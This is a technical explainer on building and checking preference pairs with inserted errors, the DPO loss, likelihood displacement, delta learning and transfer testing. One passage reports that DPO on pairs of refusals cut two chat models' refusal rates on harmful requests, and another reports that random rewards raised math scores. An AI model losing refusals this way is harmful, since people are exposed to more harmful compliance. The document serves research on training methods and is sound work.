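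A developer can remove some shortcuts while making the pairs. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, the largest share of rejected answers swap one item for another, because adding or omitting an item would make length a clue. Reversing the pair for a changed prompt, as with the 40-dollar note, removes more shortcuts. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, a model trained with ordinary one-way DPO, without reversed pairs, still ranked the original pairs correctly. But when the prompt changed so that the rejected answer became the better fit, it ranked the two answers correctly in only 6.8% of 146 new cases.

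### The paraphrase test

A classifier can show that a shortcut exists, but not whether the trained model uses it. To test this, a developer can change the style of the texts without changing their content and check whether the gain remains.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) is a good example of the test, although its training data are expert ratings rather than corrupted texts. The ratings come from a dataset that Cooper and colleagues began. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, a team at the safety organisation Redwood Research created it, and it now has 1,461 critiques of 560 position texts. Cooper and colleagues warned that the model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while the long ones they had written themselves were almost always strong. A judge could therefore do well just by recognising from the style who had written a critique.

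The judge is Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, fine-tuned to give each critique a single digit from 0 to 9. The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways, and the trained judge ranked new critiques better than the untrained one in all five. Most of the improvement came from weak critiques. This is how the judges handled junk critiques, those that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower, in one of the test sets:

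| Source of the junk critique | Number | Mean score, untrained judge | Scored 0.9 or higher, untrained judge | Scored 0.9 or higher, trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by a person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained judge apparently favored fluent, confident writing, and training may only have taught it to penalize that style. But the comparison between the two rows is not quite fair, because judge models had helped choose the model-written critiques for the dataset. The junk among those critiques was therefore somewhat more likely to be the kind that judge models overrate.

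The researchers then had the judges rate rewritten versions of the critiques. The trained judge kept its advantage on the new wording, so memorised wording can't explain the improvement. Ratings of the rewrites also stayed very close to ratings of the originals, but this was already true before training, so it is much weaker evidence of what the training taught.

Mandarin translations gave mixed results, with the trained judge doing worse than the untrained one in two of the five divisions. This may be partly because training stopped too early, after three passes through the data. In a follow-up on one division, twelve passes reduced the ranking error on the Mandarin versions from 0.0835 to 0.0547, compared with 0.0980 for the untrained judge. In English, the error fell from 0.0758 to 0.0532, compared with 0.1106 for the untrained judge. Longer training may not help as much in the other four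 divisions. Passing the test makes it less likely that a judge relies on a shortcut but can't rule it out, because some cues, such as how many points a critique makes, survive both rewriting and translation.

### Errors that models don't make

A model can learn little from corrupted examples if they contain errors it would never make, even when the labels are correct and there is no obvious shortcut. This mismatch between the errors in the data and the model's own errors can also weaken training in self-correction. Some researchers therefore use plausible negative samples, which are wrong solutions made to look as sound as correct ones.

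It is unclear how realistic an error needs to be. In *DIARC*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) compared several kinds of damage on ARC puzzles, in which the model must work out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They used DPO to further train three small models that had already learned from such puzzles, with the correct grid as the chosen answer and a damaged copy as the rejected one. Random damage added noise to 5% of the cells or swapped some cells at the edges of objects. Structured damage shifted the whole grid, made it coarser, or reshaped the objects in it, for instance by thinning them or filling their holes.

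The table gives average gains in percentage points for the three models on five of the six benchmarks. It omits the sixth, 1D-ARC, because each of its puzzles is a single row, which allows only shifts and random damage. The last column also leaves out ARCcommunity because it has a large effect on the averages even though its scores imply that it contains only 46 puzzles.

| Damage | Average gain | Comparisons in which the score fell | Average gain without ARCcommunity |
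|---|---|---|---|
| Reshaping objects | 2.04 | 0 of 15 | 1.29 |
| Making the grid coarser | 1.83 | 1 of 15 | 0.83 |
| Shifting the grid | 1.78 | 1 of 15 | 0.96 |
| Random damage | 1.66 | 1 of 15 | 1.16 |

Yang, Li and Wang suggest that reshaping works best because the puzzles are about objects and their shapes. This is plausible, but random damage comes second once ARCcommunity is left out, and on 1D-ARC it beat shifting for all three models. All three drops in score came from Minitron-8B on the hard ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, where it fell from 9.86% to between 9.03% and 9.31%. The largest drop amounts to one task out of 120. The paper's headline gain of 2.48 points is higher than any gain in the table because it uses the best result for each model and benchmark.

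Yang, Li and Wang also had GPT-5.4 edit the rule behind a puzzle, if possible into its opposite, and used the output of the edited rule as the rejected grid. Adding more edited puzzles did not always help. Llama-3.2-3B started at 59.38% on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 60.12% with 100 edited puzzles, 59.13% with 200 and 59.62% with 400. According to Yang, Li and Wang, GPT-5.4 repeatedly made the same few types of edit, which dominated the smaller sets. The drop from 100 to 200 is only four tasks out of 400, so it may be due to chance. But a model asked for a thousand errors may well repeat the same few, and this is easy to check by sorting the errors into types.

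#### Choosing natural errors

A developer can also collect natural errors instead of inserting them, and keep the most instructive. *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) does this for mathematics. Its checking program compares a solution with a reference solution and gives it six error scores, for drifting off the subject, missing or unnecessary steps, steps in the wrong order, contradictions, faulty algebra or arithmetic, and a wrong final answer. The overall wrongness score is a weighted sum of these.

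The dataset started with about 600,000 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model. Removing empty and garbled solutions left 520,000, removing those with almost no faults left 380,000, and removing hopeless ones left 280,000. These yielded about 10,000 pairs in which the rejected solution had a wrongness score between 0.3 and 0.7 and a clear fault in its structure or logic. In one pair, a buyer gets a 10% discount on four $3 notebooks and pays with a $20 note. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted price of $10.80, but then subtracts the original price of $12 from $20.

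Lu, Zhu and Yu compared these pairs with randomly chosen ones, labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. They trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, and the figures are percentages of test problems solved:

| Starting model | Test | Before DPO | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 55.3 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| | GSM8K | 71.9 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
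| The same model after SFT on mathematics | MATH | 65.2 | 64.1 | 67.1 |
| | GSM8K | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 76.2 | 75.3 | 77.7 |
| | GSM8K | 83.4 | 84.0 | 86.2 |

Random pairs made all three models slightly worse on MATH. Lu, Zhu and Yu attribute this to the labels, because bad reasoning can still reach a correct final answer, and one slip can make the answer wrong in an otherwise good solution. The selected pairs helped every time, by more than the usual variation between repeated runs. However, training also gave extra weight to the pairs that seemed most informative, so the selection may not explain all of the improvement. The experiment didn't include inserted errors, so it can't show that natural errors are better.

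#### Marking the faulty words

Summarisation researchers have argued most directly against inserting errors. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, agree with CoFE that artificial negatives often don't resemble real errors, and add that real errors vary by subject. In their data, errors also depended heavily on the model. On SAMSum's chats, 83% of summaries by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model contained unfaithful content, against 30% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Within those faulty summaries, the unfaithful parts made up an average of 43% and 23% of the text, respectively. Most of the text was therefore fine, so a method that treats the whole summary as bad also penalises the correct parts.

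Their remedy was to have four models write about 112,000 summaries and GPT-4o mark the exact words that the source did not support. They then tried three ways of training on the marks:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the marked words, making them less probable.
- Unlikelihood training has the same aim but rewards the model for giving probability to other words, which is more stable.
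- Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds part of the first copy's change in weights to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on SAMSum, GPT-4o's consistency score was 4.58 after SFT on faithful summaries alone. It rose to 4.64 with gradient ascent, 4.75 with unlikelihood training and 4.76 with task vector negation. The smallest model did slightly worse with task vector negation, at 4.01 against 4.04. These scores may overstate the gains because GPT-4o both marked the errors and scored the results. However, AlignScore, a separate automatic measure, also rose for every model and method on SAMSum. BARTScore mostly fell, but Huang and colleagues distrust it here because it depends on word probabilities, which their training deliberately lowers.

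The researchers did not check GPT-4o's marks against human judgement, or compare their method with DPO or with training on artificial errors. The results therefore support marking faulty words but do not test the objection to inserted errors. A developer can still use the idea with little extra work, because whoever inserts an error already knows which words are wrong.

### Checking a batch of 1,000 pairs

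These steps combine the checks above. The sample sizes are rough suggestions.

1. For each pair, record the intended error and its location. Drop pairs whose two versions are identical, and use a program to confirm the error wherever possible.
2. Compare the lengths and formatting of the two sides. Train a simple classifier on the answers from 700 pairs, without the prompts, and test it on the other 300. There is no established cut-off, but if it is almost always right, rebuild the pairs unless style is what the training is meant to change.
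3. Have a judge compare every pair in both orders, without telling it which version is corrupted. Set aside pairs where it prefers the corrupted version or changes its mind.
4. Ask someone who knows the subject to compare 100 random pairs in the same way, then show them the intended error and ask whether it really makes the text worse. If 95 pairs pass, the share of good pairs in the batch is probably between 89% and 98%. Then have them review the pairs that the judge set aside.
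5. Collect about 100 natural errors from the model to be trained and sort them into types. Do the same for the inserted errors, and make more of any type that is missing.
6. Keep 100 good pairs out of training, and rewrite both versions of each in the same style without repairing the error. Test the model on the originals and the rewrites, before and after training. If it improves only on the originals, it has probably learned a shortcut.

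## Why comparing a good answer with a damaged one changes a model

Developers usually train on preference pairs with DPO. Its loss, the number that training lowers, has a short formula. Working through it by hand shows how a single inserted error can change a model and how training can make the correct answer less likely.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of RL on preferences, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the reference model. For any given reward, the ideal model has a known formula. It takes the probability that the reference model gives an answer, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), and divides by a constant Z so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

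> reward = β × log(p/q) + β × log Z

Here p is the answer's probability under the ideal model and q its probability under the reference model. The derivation then uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Z depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the model being trained in place of the ideal one gives the loss for one pair:

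> loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(c)/q(c)) − log(p(r)/q(r)) ] )

- c is the chosen answer and r the rejected one, both to the same prompt.
- p(c) and p(r) are the probabilities that the model being trained gives to each whole answer.
- q(c) and q(r) are the same probabilities under the reference model, which stays fixed.
- β is a positive number set by the developer. In the original RL goal, it is the price of drifting from the reference model.
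- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, here the estimated chance that c is the better answer. The logarithms are natural ones.

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. When the model starts out identical to the reference model, both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693 for every pair.

Each update pushes the probability of the good answer up and that of the damaged answer down. The push is strongest when the trained model's probability, divided by the reference model's, is still higher for the damaged answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

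### Two answers that differ in one number

A language model calculates the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Suppose the two answers are "6 × 4 = 24" and "6 × 4 = 28", with each number treated as one token. The tokens in "6 × 4 =" follow the same text in both answers, so their log probabilities are the same and cancel when the loss subtracts one sum from the other. The first tokens that affect the loss are 24 and 28.

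Text after the corrupted step does not cancel, even where the words are identical. Both solutions continue with "50 −", but the preceding text contains 24 in one and 28 in the other, so the model can give the continuation different probabilities. DPO therefore also lowers the probability of the correct subtraction after the error, unless the developer ends both answers right after the corrupted step, as *PORT* does.

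The problem is worse when answers contain a lot of fixed formatting. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn text into structured records, where a right and a wrong record may differ in one label among many brackets and field names. They argue that DPO spreads its update over the formatting instead of concentrating it on the label. *TD-DPO* (2026), on conversations about autism interventions, builds pairs that differ in only a few key tokens and weights the differing and shared tokens separately.

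The position of the error may matter too. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) compared a DPO-trained model with its reference model token by token and found that they differed most at the start of an answer. In ordinary preference pairs, the two answers usually diverge within a few words. A proof with an error in its last line provides no signal until that line, so results from ordinary pairs may not be a good guide to how well a model learns from such errors.

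### How the right answer can become less likely

Suppose that after "6 × 4 =" the reference model gives 24 a probability of 0.6 and 28 a probability of 0.2. All other tokens share the remaining 0.2. With β at 0.2, here are two possible results of training:

| | 24 | 28 | All other tokens | 24 relative to 28 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3 times as likely | 0.693 |
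| Result A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 7 times | 0.612 |
| Result B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 10 times | 0.580 |

For result A, log(0.7/0.6) is 0.154 and log(0.1/0.2) is −0.693. The difference is 0.847, and multiplying it by β gives 0.169. Since σ(0.169) is 0.542, the loss is −log 0.542 = 0.612. For result B, the two logarithms are −0.182 and −1.386, the difference is 1.204, and the loss is 0.580.

Result B has the lower loss even though the model now gets the sum right less often. The loss depends only on how likely 24 is relative to 28, so it isn't affected by the 0.45 probability that now goes to other tokens, most of which are also wrong.

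The formula allows result B but is not enough to produce it. If training could adjust each token's score separately, the update would raise the score of 24, lower that of 28 and leave the rest unchanged, so 24 would always become more likely. In a real model, tokens share parameters, so changing the scores of 24 and 28 also changes the scores of other tokens.

#### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this problem "likelihood displacement". The average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the preference loss. Several groups had already noticed it, including Pal and colleagues (2024), who proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots an example in which the chosen answer's probability slowly rises and then falls, while the rejected answer's probability falls throughout.

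Razin and colleagues reproduced the effect with a single prompt and one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. After brief SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one randomly selected prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over the ten runs.

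| Model | Chosen token | Rejected token | Probability of chosen token | Tokens that became more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mainly forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

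The fall from 0.99 to 0.03 is harmless, though it looks the most alarming, because the model still says yes with different capitalization or spacing. The results for No and Never are much worse, because training a model to prefer one of these ways of disagreeing over the other made it more likely to agree.

Their explanation is geometric. The model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), and a token scores highly when its vector points in a similar direction to the model's internal state. DPO moves that state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction removes much of what they share, and what remains may point towards an unrelated or even opposite word. In longer answers, the effect also depends on the model's internal states as it reads each answer.

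Displacement is a concern for corrupted examples because a clean example and its corrupted copy are nearly identical. Pal and colleagues had suggested that displacement happens when it takes few edits to turn one answer into the other. Razin and colleagues tested this by training models on sets of 512 pairs that varied in similarity. The number of edits did not predict displacement, but a score based on the similarity of the model's internal states for the two answers ranked the sets perfectly by displacement. These pairs came from UltraFeedback, where the two answers are generally written separately, so even the most similar pairs were probably less alike than a proof and its corrupted copy. Pairs with high scores also tended to have a longer rejected answer, so length is worth checking when a corruption adds text.

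The same researchers found that displacement can make a model less safe. They had two chat models write two replies to each harmful request, and marked refusals as better than compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal over another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests held out of training. In a well-made corrupted pair, the rejected answer is worse, which removes one cause of this failure. The lost probability can still go to a third answer that is worse than both.

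*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) offers another possible cause of displacement. Updating the model on one answer also affects answers with a similar meaning, so training on one pair can undo some of the effect of training on another. This may contribute to displacement in large datasets, but it can't explain it in a model trained on a single prompt.

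#### Adding an imitation term

The usual remedy is to add an SFT term, which also rewards the model for making the chosen answer likely:

> total loss = DPO loss − λ × log p(c)

When λ, the weight of the new term, is 0.2, the total in the notebook example is 0.795 before training, 0.683 for result A and 0.719 for result B. Result A now has a better total than result B, as it should, but result B still improves on the total before training. A small imitation term therefore discourages displacement without ruling it out. RISE, a method for training on mathematical solutions with inserted errors, also adds an imitation term.

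Pal and colleagues were among those who proposed such a term. It prevented the drop in refusals in the refusal experiment, but Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose two answers had the least similar internal states. A developer who has deliberately made every pair similar would lose a lot by filtering this way, including many of the subtle errors.

Fodeh and colleagues instead add the imitation term only for chosen tokens that the model gives a low probability. Their rejected records contain small, plausible errors: 40% follow confusions that experts identified, and 60% follow mistakes that the fine-tuned model made on separate validation data. On SciERC, a test of information extraction from scientific text, their method improved the scores for labels and links by 11.59% relative to SFT. It also beat the strongest DPO variants in every comparison.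 The improvement over SFT combines the effects of the pairs and the new term, so it doesn't measure the term's effect alone.

### Learning from two weak answers

The loss compares the two answers only with each other, so the chosen answer doesn't have to be good. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference in quality between the two answers (the delta), even when it already writes better answers than the chosen one. SFT on the same chosen answer would not help and might make the model worse.

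A deliberately simple experiment scored each answer by its number of bold section headings, with more headings treated as better. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Average number of headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
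| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards three headings, whereas DPO taught it that more was better, and it continued until almost every word was a heading. This supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that a model can overshoot when its training pairs give a direction but no stopping point. This isn't a risk when training for fewer errors in arguments, because an argument can't have too few errors, but a model trained to prefer more caution or more detail can easily go too far.

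In a second experiment, the paired answers differed in general quality. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2. The gain of 0.4 is small, but none of the training answers were better than those the model could already write.

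#### The large-scale result

The main experiment started from an intermediate version of Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model. Tülu 3's developers had made its preference pairs by collecting answers from strong models and paying about $10,000 to have GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took each chosen answer from one small model and each rejected answer from a smaller one in the same family. They assumed the larger model's answer was better and did not score either. The averages below cover eleven benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

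| Source of the pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average after training | GSM8K, model that wrote the chosen answers | GSM8K after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 57.2 | | 76.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
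| Tülu 3's original pairs | Several strong models | 63.0 | Several strong models | 84.2 |

The best of the cheap datasets therefore matched the original one. About a third of its average gain came from AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge to compare replies to open-ended requests, but the two datasets still perform equally well without that benchmark. GPT-4o rated the larger model's answer as better in 80.5% of pairs. Relabelling the pairs with its ratings gave an average of 62.9, slightly worse than assuming the larger model's answer was always better.

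Some of the gains support the hypothesis better than others. The trained model's MATH score rose from 31.2 to 42.6 with the best pairs, but the small Qwen model that wrote the chosen answers scores 63.1, so those answers were not weak. The GSM8K result with Qwen 1.5B is better evidence, because that model scores ten points below the one it helped improve.

Geng and colleagues also proved a simplified version of the hypothesis. A student and two teachers each draw a straight boundary between two classes, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. Let a₀, a₁ and a₂ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the true boundary, with 1 a perfect match. Training helps, under some further conditions, if

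> (a₁ − a₂) × (1 − a₀²) − a₀ × overlap > 0

The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers reinforces the student's existing errors. With many dimensions, it is usually close to zero. The useful part on the left shrinks as the student improves. With a gap of 0.1 between the teachers, it is 0.036 for a student at 0.8 and about 0.01 for one at 0.95. If language models behave similarly, the same pairs will help a strong model less, and a shared bias is more likely to cancel the benefit.

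### Differences that do not help

Widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Once the chosen answers were as good as those of the model being trained, improving them further also made little difference.

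Training on two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. In both, the chosen answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, so even the rejected answers were far better than the trained model's own. Chosen and rejected answers both became less likely during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour. The same could happen with an expert's proof that contains one inserted error, since most of the rejected text is better than what a small model would write. The text before the error is the same in both proofs and cancels out, which limits the damage, but the text after the error does not cancel.

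Answers from a smaller model don't always provide a useful contrast. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to prefer answers from a 7-billion-parameter search model over those from its 3-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, fell by 1.3 points. In the datasets the paper checked, the preferred answers were right more often overall, but checking the final answers against the correct ones distinguished the two in only 17.6 to 23.6% of pairs. In most of the other pairs, both answers were wrong.

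*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) warns that using only two models to write all the pairs makes it easy for the trained model to learn shortcuts, because the two models' answers differ in the same ways throughout the dataset. For instance, suppose the better model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the weaker one in 10%. A rule that prefers the answer with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, picks the better model's answer 90% of the time.

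A corrupted copy avoids most of this problem because it otherwise matches the original. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the gap between two models from the gap within a particular pair of answers. Choosing two models sets only the average gap between their answers, while inserting an error lets the developer control the gap in each pair. Geng and colleagues suggest targeted corruptions as a future source of pairs but did not test them, so their results show that a model can learn from a contrast between answers, but not that an inserted error provides a good contrast.

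### What each half of the loss contributes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, separated DPO into positive learning, which makes the chosen answer more likely, and negative learning, which makes the rejected answer less likely. Throughout training, they measured whether each one moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end.

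Researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and used prompts from a different dataset to measure how positive and negative learning affected the model's movement towards its final answers. Early in training, positive learning helped this movement and negative learning worked against it. Negative learning began to help at around step 3,500, and positive learning worked against the movement after about step 5,500.

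Wang and colleagues tested whether DPO works better without positive or negative learning at the stage when it works against the final answers. They trained one model without negative learning for the first 3,000 steps, and continued another from step 6,000 of ordinary DPO without positive learning. Both changes gave worse win rates or less stable training, so each kind of learning seems to usefully restrain the other. The experiment doesn't show what happens if negative learning stops late in training, when it has begun to shape the answers.

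Gradually shifting the emphasis from positive to negative learning worked better than removing one of them. Ordinary DPO gave Qwen3-1.7B a win rate of 72.1% against its SFT version, and several schedules that made this shift raised the rate to between 83.6% and 87.9%. For Llama3-8B, the rate rose from 67.1% to between 69.5% and 77.5%. With Pythia, however, performance declined markedly under two of three schedules once negative learning dominated. GPT-5.5 judged the Qwen and Llama comparisons without correction for length, so longer answers may account for part of the gains.

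Wang and colleagues suggest that negative learning shifts probability from the rejected answer to other answers the model was already likely to give. If so, the benefit of a corrupted example depends on what those answers are. A model that was already fairly likely to answer 24 to 6 × 4 will probably move towards 24, while one that wasn't may move to another wrong number.

### A new distinction or an existing ability

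Training on pairs of good and corrupted answers could improve a model in two ways. It may teach the model a distinction it could not make before, such as the difference between a valid step and one that merely looks valid. Or the model may already be able to make the distinction, and the training makes it do so more reliably.

Rafailov and colleagues describe preference training in the second way, as selecting good behaviour from a model's wide range of knowledge and abilities. A coding model must know common mistakes to correct them, but should not make them when it writes code. The simplified proof by Geng and colleagues fits the first explanation better, because the student moves towards a boundary that neither it nor the teachers had found. Their language model results fit both explanations. Reversing the pairs removed the gain, but this would also happen if training only selected an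 existing ability, because the pairs would still have to favour using it.

The two explanations make different predictions about transfer:

| Test | If the pairs teach a new distinction | If they bring out an existing ability |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of error missing from the training data | Little gain unless they require the same distinction | Gain if the model could already detect them |
| A different kind of task | Gain only where the new distinction is useful | Possible gain wherever the model was underusing the same ability |
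| Problems the untrained model fails in a great many attempts | Gain possible | Little or no gain |
| Training on a different kind of inserted error | Different tests improve | Much the same tests improve |

None of these studies tests the explanations against each other, and both may be partly right. A model can already know its multiplication tables but be unable to spot a gap in a proof. Pairs with wrong arithmetic could then bring out an ability the model already has, while pairs with faulty proofs could teach it a new one. Gains from random rewards are easier to explain as the model using an existing ability, because those rewards carry no information about which answers are right.

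If training on these pairs brings out abilities the model already has, the gains are more likely to transfer to other tasks but may be more limited in size. Training on easily generated arithmetic errors might then improve a model's arguments about ethics, provided that it could already argue well and was failing to check its work. If the pairs teach new distinctions, a developer who wants better reasoning in general has to find errors that occur in ethical arguments and make sure that the corrupted versions are worse.

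## How to test whether a gain carries over to other tasks

Suppose a developer trains a model to find wrong numbers in solutions to word problems, and the model then finds more of them. To claim that the model now reasons better, the developer has to show that it also improves on material unlike the training data. The developer also needs control runs, because training without any inserted errors might have produced the same gain.

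### Six levels of transfer

The table runs from the nearest tests to the farthest.

| Level | Example test for this model |
|---|---|
| New items with the same inserted errors | Find the altered number in solutions kept out of training |
| Natural errors in the same task | Find the mistake in solutions that a model got wrong on its own |
| Other kinds of error | Notice that a solution leaves out the pen, although all its sums are correct |
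| Other subjects | Find the flaw in an experiment proposal or a moral argument |
| From judging to producing | Solve new word problems and get more of them right |
| General behaviour | Admit more often to not knowing an answer, or refuse more harmful requests |

The developer should give the untrained model the same tests. Any test of finding errors also needs some clean texts, because otherwise a model that marks everything as wrong would get a perfect score. The developer can add the paraphrase test at any level to check that a gain does not depend on style.

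The order is only a rough guide. DPO on pairs of solutions trains a model to write solutions, so for that model, solving new problems is a near test and finding errors is a farther one. A gain at a far level doesn't guarantee gains at nearer ones. A model might solve more problems because it learned to write out more steps, and still be no better at spotting a wrong number.

#### An early test of far transfer

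In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) trained models on an artificial task and tested them on real ones. They designed their method, SynTra, to reduce hallucination, which here means stating things the source text does not support. In the artificial task, the model received a list of random names and had to return the first few that began with a given letter. A program can easily check whether a returned name is on the list.

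The researchers made 100,000 such examples and trained two models with 13 billion parameters, Orca and Vicuna. In some runs they updated the whole model. In others they left the model alone and tuned only a string of numbers attached to its system message, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. Half of the runs added reference data, 50,000 prompts on which the model had to keep its old behaviour. GPT-4 then looked for unsupported content in answers based on web pages, summaries of meetings, and clinical reports written from conversations between doctors and patients. The figures are average hallucination rates on these tasks, in per cent:

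| Training | Orca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 35.9 |
| Whole model, names only | 31.3 | 58.2 |
| Whole model, names and reference data | 31.5 | 33.7 |
| System message, names only | 23.6 | 48.3 |
| System message, names and reference data | 18.3 | 33.4 |

Training the whole model gave better results on the names task but usually worse results on the real tasks. A developer who tested only on new lists of names would therefore have picked the wrong method. Jones and colleagues suspect that training the whole model led it to learn more shortcuts. For example, correct answers to the names task never contain line breaks, and models trained on it often used fewer line breaks in other tasks.

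Even the best method transferred unevenly. Most of Orca's improvement came from clinical reports, where its rate fell from 47.0% to 28.6%, while Vicuna got slightly worse at summarising meetings.

A test of general behaviour can make a nearly useless model look successful if it counts only unsupported details. After whole-model training on names alone, Vicuna's clinical reports contained 85% fewer unsupported medical terms and other details, but also 99% fewer supported ones.

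### Control runs

A higher score after training on corrupted examples has many possible causes, and each control run removes one of them.

| Control | What it rules out if the gain remains larger or holds up |
|---|---|
| SFT on the clean answers alone | The good answers were enough, and the corrupted ones added nothing |
| Pairs with ordinary sampled mistakes as the rejected answers | Any wrong answer would have worked as well as an inserted error |
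| Ordinary training with equal compute | The model improved only because it trained for longer |
| The same training with random labels or rewards | The model did not need to know which answers were better |
| Several model families | The gain depends on something peculiar to one family |
| Several seeds | One run was lucky |

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. Compute is the amount of calculation a run uses, which can differ between runs with the same number of examples. DPO on 10,000 pairs processes about twice as much text as SFT on the 10,000 clean answers, so a fair SFT run would need more clean answers or a second pass through them. For a model trained with RL to recover from flawed prefills, the matching control is a model trained with the same RL but without the prefills.

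Beating SFT on the clean answers is weak evidence when those answers are weaker than the model's own, because training on them can make the model worse. Training on pairs with ordinary mistakes is a stronger baseline, and Step-Controlled DPO beat it only narrowly in some comparisons.

A test should also compare the trained model with the original model prompted with worked examples, which requires no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained with RL should at least beat this baseline.

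### When random rewards raise scores

The control with random rewards is needed because such rewards can raise a mathematics score a great deal, even though they can't teach mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *Spurious Rewards* when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

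| What the reward depended on | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The format of the answer | 13.8 |

Correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did. Without the other runs for comparison, a reader would probably credit the whole gain to the correct rewards. Random rewards often didn't improve models from the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, so testing on either family would also have exposed the problem.

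#### How chance can favour a habit

Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO, a form of RL in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the scores are random, these changes should cancel out over time.

GRPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, a technique called clipping. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 at most. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to write.

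In this model's case, that was writing computer code without running it. The model did this in 65% of its solutions before training, and random or wrong rewards raised the share to over 90%. Solutions with code were also correct more often. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary by one of the paper's co-authors, reports that runs without clipping supported this explanation.

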